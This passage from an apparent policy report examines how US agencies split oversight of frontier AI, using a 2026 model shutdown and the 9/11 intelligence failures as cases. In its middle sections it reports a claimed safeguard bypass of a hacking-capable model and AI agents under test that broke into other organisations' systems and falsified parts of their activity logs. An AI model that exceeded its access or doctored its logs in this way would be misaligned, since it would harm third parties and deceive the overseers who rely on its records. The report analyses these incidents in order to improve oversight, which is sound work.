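Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports from a copy of his letter. The administration also said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning. There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on such fears, because Fable contained the same hacking ability as Mythos, and if the safeguards had a serious hole, a foreign intelligence service could have been using it that weekend.

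Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass amounted to asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws Fable found in the demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that no company could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

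Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also acknowledges that in one case Fable had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. Anthropic had an interest in finding the bypass harmless, but its claim is easier to check than the government's because it named the models it had compared, while the government did not publish a technical case.

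The order was also poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, but the order on its face left Americans with access. Commerce apparently restricted foreigners because export controls were the power it had. Its authority to do even that was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. It's also unclear that the company exported anything, because someone who sends a question to a model on an American server never receives the model itself. A customer of Anthropic's sued on these grounds on 23 June.

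#### Who made the decision

Lutnick signed the letter, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. It also repeats Politico's list of seven officials who weighed in, which includes Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross and the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, but nobody from CAISI. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday, when the models had already been offline for three days.

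#### How access returned

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the shutdown.

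Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter from Lutnick, dated 26 June. Commerce had evaluated the risk that the models would reach the wrong users and was satisfied with the safeguards, so it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Bessent and Wiles had pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July.

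Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and faster warnings about jailbreaks. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

#### What the episode says about the fourth step

The warning travelled quickly and Lutnick acted on it, but it's not clear that anyone in government with the right expertise checked it first. Rasser could not establish whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. The obvious people to ask were CAISI's testers, who had apparently just examined the model and were in Lutnick's own department.

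On the available evidence, the alarm was false or at least greatly exaggerated. That alone doesn't count heavily against the decision, since 18 days without two models is a small loss compared with a successful attack on a power grid. The larger worry is that a true alarm might not reach senior officials in the same way. This one did because the head of one of the world's largest companies could reach the Treasury secretary. A CAISI biologist with an alarming test result can't do that, and may not be allowed into the meeting where someone else could raise it.

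### Effects on testing, sharing and action

The turf conflict seems to have done little direct harm to testing. Two sources familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it had carried on evaluating models as before. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports their account, since it shows that American models were still being tested for hacking. It compares Kimi K3 with leading American models whose safeguards the testers had switched off. In a simulated attack on a company network, the American models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average, against 17 for Kimi.

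How well CAISI tested is harder to judge. The public safety reports for Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses that Britain's institute found and none that CAISI found. The contest may have distracted CAISI, but the British institute also has far more money and more than three times the staff. CAISI may also have found weaknesses that the companies did not publish. Losing two directors in four months can't have helped recruitment, though the first departure probably had little to do with the turf conflict.

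Information sharing suffered more visibly. CAISI published no model assessments for several weeks, and it was apparently absent from meetings where it could have learned what other agencies knew. Agencies may have shared some of this information through classified channels, since the NSA and CAISI continued to work together. If they did not share it, even excellent testing would have been of limited use.

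The conflict most clearly affected government action. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on whether the government shut down Fable, although its tests may have helped to bring the model back. The centre already lacked legal power over releases before the contest began, so better relations among the agencies would not have fixed this. But a centre without such power depends on taking part in discussions, so exclusion from meetings is especially damaging.

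### Turf conflict or disagreement over policy?

Administration officials told Gold that involving Commerce, Treasury, the Pentagon and the National Cyber Director is the right approach for a technology that affects so many industries. Others in Washington argued that a flexible arrangement is better than a regulatory system that might soon be out of date. Both arguments have some force, since Treasury understands banks, the NSA understands hackers, and few people in 2025 would have designed an agency around a model like Mythos. But the case for involving many agencies depends on each being able to contribute, and the best-staffed testing office can't do that when it is kept out of meetings.

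The quarrel between Cairncross and Bessent looks most like turf conflict, because one complaint was that Treasury had become too involved. Other parts of the dispute look more like honest disagreement. Cairncross's office proposed putting the new evaluation centre under the intelligence director rather than itself, which suggests it was not simply seeking more power. The pro-industry aides wanted less oversight regardless of which agency conducted it. Commerce had a serious argument that companies would be reluctant to give their models to intelligence agencies, although this argument also protected Commerce's own role.

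Secrecy could also explain the publication halt. If officials planned a classified benchmark, they might reasonably have wanted to review what CAISI was revealing before it published more. Reports on Chinese models have since resumed, which fits this explanation but also fits a wish to avoid embarrassing American companies. Secrecy doesn't explain why CAISI should stay away from private meetings with other agencies, unless its staff lacked the necessary clearances, and no account of the contest suggests that they did.

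Disagreement about policy probably mattered at least as much as turf. Officials disagreed about whether AI testing was a civilian or an intelligence task, how much the public should know, and whether the government should be reviewing models at all. Trump could end a pure turf conflict by deciding who does what and making the agencies share their results. If the disagreement is about policy, the officials who lose will still think the decision is wrong, and they can still ask him to reverse it.

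## Risks that fall between agencies

Agencies fight over tasks they want, but some risks attract too little interest. A risk can go unexamined because no agency's mandate covers it, or because the responsible agency spends its time on work that is easier to measure or closer to its main mission. Congress or the president can fix a missing mandate by assigning the task to an agency. Neglect is harder to notice and fix because an agency is already officially responsible.

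### Why agencies neglect part of their job

Nearly every federal agency has several goals, and some of them conflict. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which must keep unsafe drugs off the market but also approve good ones quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration must encourage the growth of aviation and keep it safe. Biber argues that such agencies will systematically underperform on a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with one that is easier to measure.

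Congress can't be sure that officials share its aims, so it rewards the results it can measure, and officials respond to those rewards. This can happen even if the officials share all of Congress's aims and are neither lazy nor beholden to an industry.

Biber took this idea from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drill the basic skills the tests measure and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker has limited attention, so a bigger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards for competing tasks should be, and sometimes the employer does best to pay a fixed wage.

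Suppose a testing office has 100 days to divide between hacking tests and tests for loss of control, and that t days spent on either are worth 10√t to the public. Splitting the days evenly is worth about 141. If Congress rewards the office for each hacking test but can't tell a good loss-of-control test from a bad one, the office gains most by spending all 100 days on hacking. Its record will look excellent, but its work will be worth only 100 to the public.

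An employer can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger rewards for the first. They also find that only one person should be responsible for each task, which seems to contradict the case for redundancy. But their model is about dividing up work and doesn't include the possibility that one person catches a danger another has missed.

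An agency could in principle solve the problem by finding better ways to measure its neglected goals. Biber doubts that many will, because habit, mission and professional training all discourage it, and some goals may never be measurable. Measurement is a serious problem for AI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress towards improving itself. Methods for testing hacking and weapons knowledge are unsettled too, but a hacking test usually has a clear result, since the model either gets into the target or doesn't.

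### Ting's model of joint and separate tasks

A legislature may be able to prevent some neglect by choosing which tasks share an agency. Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, models this choice. His later work on redundancy asks how many agencies should do one task. Here every task has exactly one agency, and the legislature decides whether two tasks should have the same one. The game goes as follows:

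1. The legislature gives both tasks to one agency, or gives each task its own agency.
2. It sets each agency's budget and promises rewards that depend on which tasks succeed. A reward could be a bigger future budget, lighter oversight or more autonomy.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on its tasks. The legislature can't see this choice, and the agency can move money between tasks or keep some for its own comfort.
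4. Each task succeeds or fails, partly by chance. The legislature sees the results and delivers the rewards.

To make a task succeed with probability φ, an agency must put in effort mφ², where m reflects how much effort the task takes. A success is worth 1 to the legislature, so its ideal φ is 1/(2m), where the benefit of raising φ slightly equals the extra effort required. If the agency values a success by w more than a failure, its own ideal is w/(2m). The agency therefore wants a higher probability of success than the legislature does when w is greater than 1.

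Ting proves that the legislature should separate the tasks if w is at least 1 for either of them, and combine them if w is below 1 for both. (In a few special cases it makes no difference.)

Separating the tasks lets the legislature control a keen agency through its budget alone. The legislature can give an agency with one task exactly enough money for the level of effort it wants, and the agency will spend all of it on that task. An agency with two tasks can divert money from the one it likes less.

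Suppose m is 1 for both tasks, and that officials value success at trade promotion at 2 and success at safety testing at 0.5. The legislature wants each task to succeed half the time. With separate agencies, it spends 0.25 on promotion, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and 0.0625 on testing, which succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If it gives the same total to a joint agency and offers no rewards, promotion succeeds 54 per cent of the time and testing 14 per cent. Rewards for testing could partly correct this, but the legislature would still do at least as well with two agencies.

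Budgets are much less useful when the agency is less keen than the legislature on both tasks, because it won't spend extra money on either. The legislature then needs to offer rewards, and a joint agency lets it offer a bonus for succeeding at both tasks. Working harder on one task then increases what the agency gains from succeeding at the other.

Ting applies the model to air support for American ground troops. The Air Force prefers to attack targets farther from the front line, so if it ran all military aircraft, it would probably neglect the troops. This gives the Army and the Marine Corps a reason to keep their own aircraft, even though reformers have called the arrangement wasteful.

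### Should one department both test AI and promote it?

The Commerce Department promotes American exports and also houses CAISI. If its leaders care more about AI sales than Congress does, Ting's result supports moving CAISI's testing out of the department. Congress could instead try to reserve part of Commerce's budget for testing, but agencies often find ways around such limits. In the 1990s, California's legislature tried to use a new accounting system to make the state transport department spend money as legislators wanted, with limited success.

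If Commerce's leaders are less keen than Congress on both tasks, Ting's model implies that Congress should keep them together. But this works only if Congress can reward success, and Congress can learn little about the quality of the tests from a year without a disaster. Ting shows that when a legislature can't reward results, separating tasks is never worse than combining them. The case for separation therefore looks stronger for safety testing than for most government work.

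The model leaves out two effects that matter here. First, merging tasks may save money, since a department that already works with AI companies may find it easier to get access to their AI models. Second, a good test can directly harm promotion, because a public warning about an AI model may reduce its developer's sales. In the model, promotion harms testing only by taking its money. Biber calls tasks that conflict directly substitutes, and they give officials a reason to neglect testing even when it is well funded.

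Biber thinks that splitting an agency is often impractical when its goals are closely connected. Another option is to have a second agency monitor the first. The second agency can act as a "lobbyist", which comments on decisions, or as a "regulator", which can block them. The Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, has regulatory power over federal projects that threaten endangered species. A regulator is more likely to protect a neglected goal, but it also causes more delay and litigation. CAISI is at best a lobbyist in this sense, so it needs to be included when decisions are made.

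In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime like the FAA's. As Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. But Biber cites the FAA as an example of an agency with conflicting goals, so Congress should probably give the AI tester the FAA's powers without a similar duty to encourage the industry.

### Who covers each risk

The table applies these distinctions to five risks from frontier AI. "Must" means that a law, a presidential directive or a department's own mandate assigns the work. No such law, directive or mandate requires a federal agency to test every frontier model.

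| Risk | Who must look | Who may look | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which must maintain the hacking benchmark; CAISI, under Commerce's mandate | Any agency that a developer lets in | Commerce, through export controls; the FBI and prosecutors after an attack |
| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI, under Commerce's mandate | Energy Department laboratories | Commerce, through export controls |
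| Theft of model weights | No federal agency has to inspect the companies' security | The NSA and the Energy Department, with willing companies | The FBI, after a theft |
| Loss of human control | National-security agencies, for the systems they adopt | CAISI | Those agencies, by refusing to use a system |
| AI that automates AI research | No federal agency | CAISI, if companies give it access | No agency has a clear power |

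The June order also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. According to Horizon, the FBI leads federal investigations of such intrusions. These powers suit cases where a person deliberately uses AI to commit a crime, but they are a poor fit when a model breaks into a computer without anyone intending it to, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent.

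CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks, but only because the Commerce Department has chosen to have it do so. In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was in doubt, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the work could go to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. When several agencies could take on a task, it can easily end up with none of them. Horizon also reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, expects AI to have a "Mythos moment" in biology soon, although many experts are sceptical. Health agencies, like Treasury, may get their role only after a shock.

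Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The White House lists protection against theft among the aims of the June order, but the order doesn't direct anyone to check how well companies guard their weights. The NSA can help companies that want help, but those may well be the more careful ones. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that the state requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. But a California State Assembly committee analysis notes that the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a company can describe weak protection and still comply.

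Most evidence about loss of control is inside the companies, which usually run their newest models before anyone else can. California requires summaries on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but they cover only "any assessment" that a company has made. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and no law sets a minimum for that assessment, a company has a reason to do a weak one or none. Published assessments may also be incomplete. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in September of failing to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control.

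AI that automates AI research has the weakest coverage. A company could use such a model for months without releasing it, so a review tied to release would come too late. Export controls would also have little effect on a model that stays inside American offices, except perhaps by restricting foreign employees. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI work with the companies to develop ways to measure self-improvement. Khan objects that a duty to monitor something can't bind anyone until there is a way to measure it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also lists self-improvement among the problems that California's law leaves for later.

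### Does the June order cover hacking well?

The June order focuses on hacking and covers other risks thinly. The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and the order never mentions biology, chemical weapons, loss of control or the automation of research. In practice, coverage is somewhat better than the text suggests because CAISI tests for some of these dangers anyway.

Officials seem to have emphasized hacking in the order because Mythos had just frightened the banks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory might also explain the emphasis, since hacking is the easiest of the five to score, but the timing supports the simpler explanation.

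Even hacking is less well covered than it looks. The benchmark measures how well a model can hack when asked, but not whether it will hack unasked or whether the company's test environment can contain it. The government also gets its 30 days of access shortly before a model goes to trusted partners, when the company may already have been running it for weeks. The incidents that companies began to disclose in July 2026 fell into this gap.

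### Who heard about the 2026 testing incidents

In several incidents disclosed from July 2026, AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the breach to its tests. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations.

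#### Whom the companies had to tell

The obvious candidate was California's Office of Emergency Services, which must receive reports of "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena explain that the laws in California, New York and Illinois define this term identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

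In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the OpenAI incident met all of these conditions. They considered the higher risk of catastrophe the hardest to establish, and the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. An outside investigation later found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. The same definition would exclude the theft of a model's weights if the thief hadn't yet hurt anyone with them.

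The June order creates no duty to report incidents. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but Khan notes that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition four years later. The statute reproduced by Counsel Stack lets California's emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, but this option is of little use until such a rule exists.

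#### Whom they told and who investigated

OpenAI told the public and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The public record doesn't make clear whether OpenAI also told a federal agency. The investigators agreed to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or response. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from their inquiry, but it couldn't establish whether the company should have stopped the tests earlier.

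California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation, in which he may be able to ask the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to ask. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. No public account shows that CAISI, the NSA or the FBI investigated, though the FBI often keeps its investigations secret. OpenAI decided for itself what to do next, and Gold reported in August that the company would stop training models for several weeks while it made internal changes.

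Detection failed here mostly because nobody combined the signals. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose it was. OpenAI had odd activity in its own systems. No agency was responsible for comparing the two. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, says that the incidents at the three companies reportedly involved one testing vendor. An office that received reports from all three could have noticed this quickly. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May that the company hadn't disclosed. If OpenAI had reported it at the time, someone might have asked about the company's tests before the breach at Hugging Face.

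#### What a wider duty to report would require

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener believes that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill did include yearly outside audits, which don't depend on a company recognising that it has something to report. Newsom's office replied that the current law was designed to be updated as threats change.

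Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This requirement would have covered the July incidents, but it could also produce a very large number of reports. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. At one hour each, 20,000 reports would keep about ten analysts busy for a year, and many of them would probably be trivial.

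Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise reports and send most of them periodically, with rapid reports only for the most severe incidents. The recipient would still need to be able to understand and compare the reports. Arnold and Llerena argue that for national-security and loss-of-control risks, the recipient will often have to be the federal government, because states lack the expertise. Yet some state laws restrict what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, so a state office could receive a warning and be unable to pass it on.

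## Counterterrorism before September 11

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al Qaeda terrorists hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. During the previous twenty months, officials in several agencies had come across two of the hijackers, an associate of a third, and a man who could barely fly but wanted to learn to handle a Boeing 747, but nobody combined these leads. Investigators later reconstructed the leads almost day by day, leaving an unusually detailed record of how divided agencies can miss a catastrophe.

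### Who was looking for terrorist plots

No single agency had the job of finding plots against the United States. *Spying Blind*, by the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007), counts 46 agencies that shared counterterrorism work without a common strategy or budget. The work was divided mainly by geography. The CIA worked abroad, and the 1947 law that created it gave it no police powers or internal security role. The FBI worked mostly at home, through 56 field offices that largely set their own priorities.

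Zegart finds that before September 11, nobody was clearly responsible for following suspected terrorists' calls or movements in and out of the United States. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, states that the NSA did not seek warrants to collect communications between people in the United States and foreign countries because it believed this was the FBI's role.

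Other agencies had smaller roles. The State Department kept a watchlist of about 60,000 known and suspected terrorists, and by 1998 border officials had used it to turn away 97 of them. But immigration inspectors told the Commission they hadn't known that their name checks were partly meant to catch terrorists. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had its own no-fly list of 12 names. The longtime head of the FAA's security division first heard of the State Department's list at a hearing in 2004.

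The FAA had several layers of security, so that if one failed, another could stop an attacker. But officials planned every layer for attackers who would hide a bomb or hijack a plane and negotiate. Airlines searched the checked bags of suspicious passengers for explosives, but let people carry knives with blades under four inches. Officials had rejected a ban on all knives in 1993, partly because more sensitive metal detectors would have caused too many false alarms. Flight crews learned to cooperate with hijackers. Attackers who were willing to die could therefore get past every layer, which made this a common-mode failure.

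White House counterterrorism coordinator Richard Clarke chaired a group that worked on both foreign and domestic threats. National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice and her deputy relied on the group to connect the two, and did not think it was their job to coordinate domestic agencies. But according to the 9/11 Commission, Clarke's group never told those agencies how to respond to the alarming reports of summer 2001. The foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks abroad, while the domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of terrorists already settled in the United States. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it, although the FBI had the authority to look for them.

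### The wall between intelligence and criminal cases

The FBI ran criminal investigations to convict people of past terrorist attacks and intelligence investigations to gather information about possible future ones. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created special warrants for monitoring agents of foreign powers. Investigators could get one without evidence of a crime. To stop prosecutors from using these warrants to get around the ordinary rules, the courts required that the primary purpose of the surveillance be foreign intelligence.

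Intelligence agents and prosecutors shared information informally until the mid-1990s. Then Justice Department officials began to worry that a judge might throw out a case because the two groups had worked too closely together. In July 1995, Attorney General Janet Reno issued formal procedures that required agents to share relevant intelligence with prosecutors but regulated how they did it.

People almost immediately misunderstood the 1995 procedures. A Justice Department office made itself the gatekeeper for all such information and threatened to stop submitting the FBI's warrant requests if it lost control. The FBI's deputy director told agents that sharing too much could end their careers. Agents came to believe that they couldn't give criminal investigators any FISA information, and eventually any intelligence at all. The NSA added restrictions to its reports on Osama bin Laden. Three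 reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that officials routinely ignored the intent of the procedures.

Officials called this barrier "the wall". It was based more on custom than on law, and much of it was inside the FBI, where it separated agents who sometimes worked on the same squad.

### The two hijackers the CIA found in Malaysia

In January 2000, the CIA watched a gathering of al Qaeda operatives in Kuala Lumpur. It photographed Khalid al-Mihdhar and learned his full name and passport number, and that he had a US visa. It also noticed Nawaf al-Hazmi, whose full name it learned in March. The CIA had done the first two steps of detection well, by looking in the right place and suspecting that the men were dangerous.

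The men then flew to Bangkok, where the CIA lost them. Zegart recounts in the blog post *9/11* that five days after they disappeared, one CIA official was still telling his superiors that the men were under surveillance.

Nobody put Mihdhar on the watchlist or told the FBI about his visa. In March 2000 the CIA received a cable saying that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in its bin Laden unit opened the cable, but none acted on it, and the officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work. More than 50 CIA officials had access to the information about the two men, according to the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*.

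In January 2001 the CIA gained more reason to see Mihdhar as dangerous when an informant it shared with the FBI recognised another man in a photograph from Malaysia as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the American warship USS Cole. The FBI agents investigating that bombing did not learn of the connection until after September 11. The informant spoke almost no English, the CIA officer usually didn't translate for his FBI colleague, and the identification appeared only in internal CIA reports. The 9/11 Commission presents this as a case where information got lost despite goodwill on both sides.

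On 11 June, a CIA analyst and an FBI analyst from headquarters showed the photographs to the Cole investigators in New York. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's trip to Los Angeles but didn't mention either. He later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst had NSA reports that would have interested the investigators, but she thought the wall prevented her from sharing them. She also assumed that her CIA colleague would volunteer anything important. Mihdhar received a new American visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

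A CIA official asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit to reread the old cables in her free time. By 21 August she had found both Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, and she immediately understood what they meant. CIA officials had reread the same cables in May, but the one who pursued the matter was thinking about an attack in Southeast Asia. The difference may have been individual talent, but one would also hope that someone trained in a different agency would read the evidence differently.

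By 24 August both men were on the watchlist, but they were already in the country. FBI headquarters then asked the New York office to find Mihdhar, but marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. New York assigned it to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. An experienced agent from the Cole investigation asked to help, but headquarters wrongly told him that the wall prevented it. The Cole case already gave him grounds to search for Mihdhar.

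The evidence was therefore stuck at the third step for about nineteen months. Someone finally assembled it, but it did not get past the fourth step because no senior official heard about the search. Mihdhar and Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. That night, the FBI used public records to find Mihdhar's correct San Diego address within hours.

### The Phoenix memo

On 10 July 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, warned that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He had been reading old files and noticed how many people of interest to the FBI were studying aviation in Arizona. His memo went to officials at FBI headquarters and two agents in New York. He recommended that the FBI list the country's flight schools, contact them, look into getting students' visa information, and discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies.

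The FBI did not act on Williams's recommendations. The managers he addressed the memo to didn't see it until after the attacks, and he told Congress that he had expected it to go to "the bottom of the pile". Headquarters forwarded it to only one other field office, and nobody sent it to the CIA or the FAA. Williams had noticed a pattern across several cases, but his warning stayed inside the FBI, and nobody combined it with evidence from elsewhere.

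The memo alone probably could not have stopped the attacks. Williams was more worried about bombs on planes than about suicide pilots, and the Commission didn't think that prompt action on his advice would have uncovered the plot. Zegart points to a more promising lead, the memo's main suspect, who turned out to be an associate of the hijacker Hani Hanjour. Williams opened an investigation of the man, but the FBI soon closed it because he was abroad. When he later returned to the United States, no border agency had a procedure for telling Williams.

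### The arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui

On 15 August, a flight school in Minnesota called the FBI about Zacarias Moussaoui, a student who had paid in cash to train on a Boeing 747 simulator although he had no pilot's licence. Agents in Minneapolis found that he held jihadist beliefs and could not explain the $32,000 in his bank account. The agent on the case suspected he was planning to hijack a plane. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa.

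The agents wanted to search his laptop, but FBI headquarters didn't think there was enough evidence for a criminal warrant. To get a FISA warrant, they had to connect him to a foreign power. French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but the FBI's lawyers considered that link insufficient. When a headquarters agent complained that the Minneapolis office was trying to get people worked up, a Minneapolis supervisor answered that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center.

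The agencies shared news of this case fairly well. By 24 August, the CIA was describing Moussaoui as a possible "suicide hijacker" in a cable to London and Paris. On 4 September, FBI headquarters sent the facts to the CIA, the FAA and four other agencies, but left out the agent's opinion that Moussaoui planned to hijack a plane. The Minneapolis field office sent the agent to the local FAA office to supply the missing details, but the FAA apparently did nothing.

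On 23 August, CIA Director George Tenet received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered it the FBI's case and didn't raise it with the FBI or the White House. The FBI, unlike the CIA, could make arrests in the United States, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that its acting director heard about the case before the attacks.

Ahmed Ressam, a terrorist in American custody, recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks. The Commission believed that Ressam's identification would have been enough to get the search warrant approved.

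### Zegart's 23 missed opportunities

Zegart used government documents, earlier inquiries and interviews with 75 current and former officials to identify when the agencies could have penetrated, and possibly disrupted, the plot. She found eleven missed opportunities at the CIA and twelve at the FBI. Her groups appear below, with each case sorted by whether it went wrong between agencies, inside one agency, or both. This sorting is not Zegart's, and some of the cases are debatable.

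| Missed opportunities | Total | Between agencies | Inside one agency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA loses the two men after the Malaysia meeting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CIA fails to watchlist them or alert the FBI | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CIA staff speak to the FBI but leave out key facts | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CIA fails to combine reports | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| FBI gives the search for the two men low priority | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
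| FBI mishandles the Phoenix memo and its main suspect | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FBI mishandles Moussaoui's arrest and the warrant | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| FBI fails to search its own files or connect its leads | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **Total** | **23** | **7** | **13** | **3** |

Thirteen of the 23 happened inside one agency, so the division of work between agencies can't explain them. On 19 July, for example, the FBI's acting director held a conference call about the terrorist threat with the heads of all 56 field offices. He asked them to have their evidence teams ready to deploy after an attack, but did not ask them to look for information about one. Over seven weeks that summer, the Phoenix, Minneapolis and New York offices each found a lead to the plot, and the agents on each case knew nothing about the other two.

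The mixed cases include "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", the CIA briefing that President Bush received on 6 August. It omitted the Phoenix memo and the CIA's own information about Mihdhar and Hazmi. It also stated that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to bin Laden. Bush later told the Commission that he had found this heartening, but the number was exaggerated. This resembles the social shirking that Sagan described.

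The simple count probably understates the harm from fragmentation. All seven failures between agencies concerned Mihdhar and Hazmi, who were perhaps the best leads to the plot. Hazmi met members of at least three of the four hijacking teams in the months before the attacks. One call to the FBI in January 2000 might have prevented most of the later failures. But a single agency might also have missed the two men, because the CIA officials who read the March 2000 cable didn't act on it themselves. Someone in the bin Laden unit would still have had to realise that a colleague elsewhere needed the information.

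#### The causes she assigns

Zegart blames three organisational weaknesses more than individual mistakes. The first is structure, which includes both the division between foreign and domestic work and the independence of the FBI's field offices. Merging the CIA and the FBI would not by itself have made the field offices less independent.

She also blames culture. CIA officers had spent the Cold War protecting secrets and were not in the habit of keeping suspected terrorists out of the country. One told congressional investigators he did not think that even the bin Laden unit had a duty to put people on the watchlist. FBI agents were used to solving crimes that had already happened. The agent in Minneapolis had Moussaoui arrested because, from his experience in criminal work, he expected an arrest to stop the illegal activity, although watching him might have revealed more about the plot.

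Incentives made matters worse. FBI agents advanced their careers by closing criminal cases, and the bureau did not promote analysts to senior positions. Only 28 of the 680 hours in its course for new agents covered counterterrorism and counterintelligence. This pattern fits Biber's argument about hard-to-measure goals, since an agency can count convictions but not attacks it prevented. A senior intelligence official told Zegart that nobody at the CIA ever ruined a career by being too restrictive with classified information.

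### The 9/11 Commission's diagnosis

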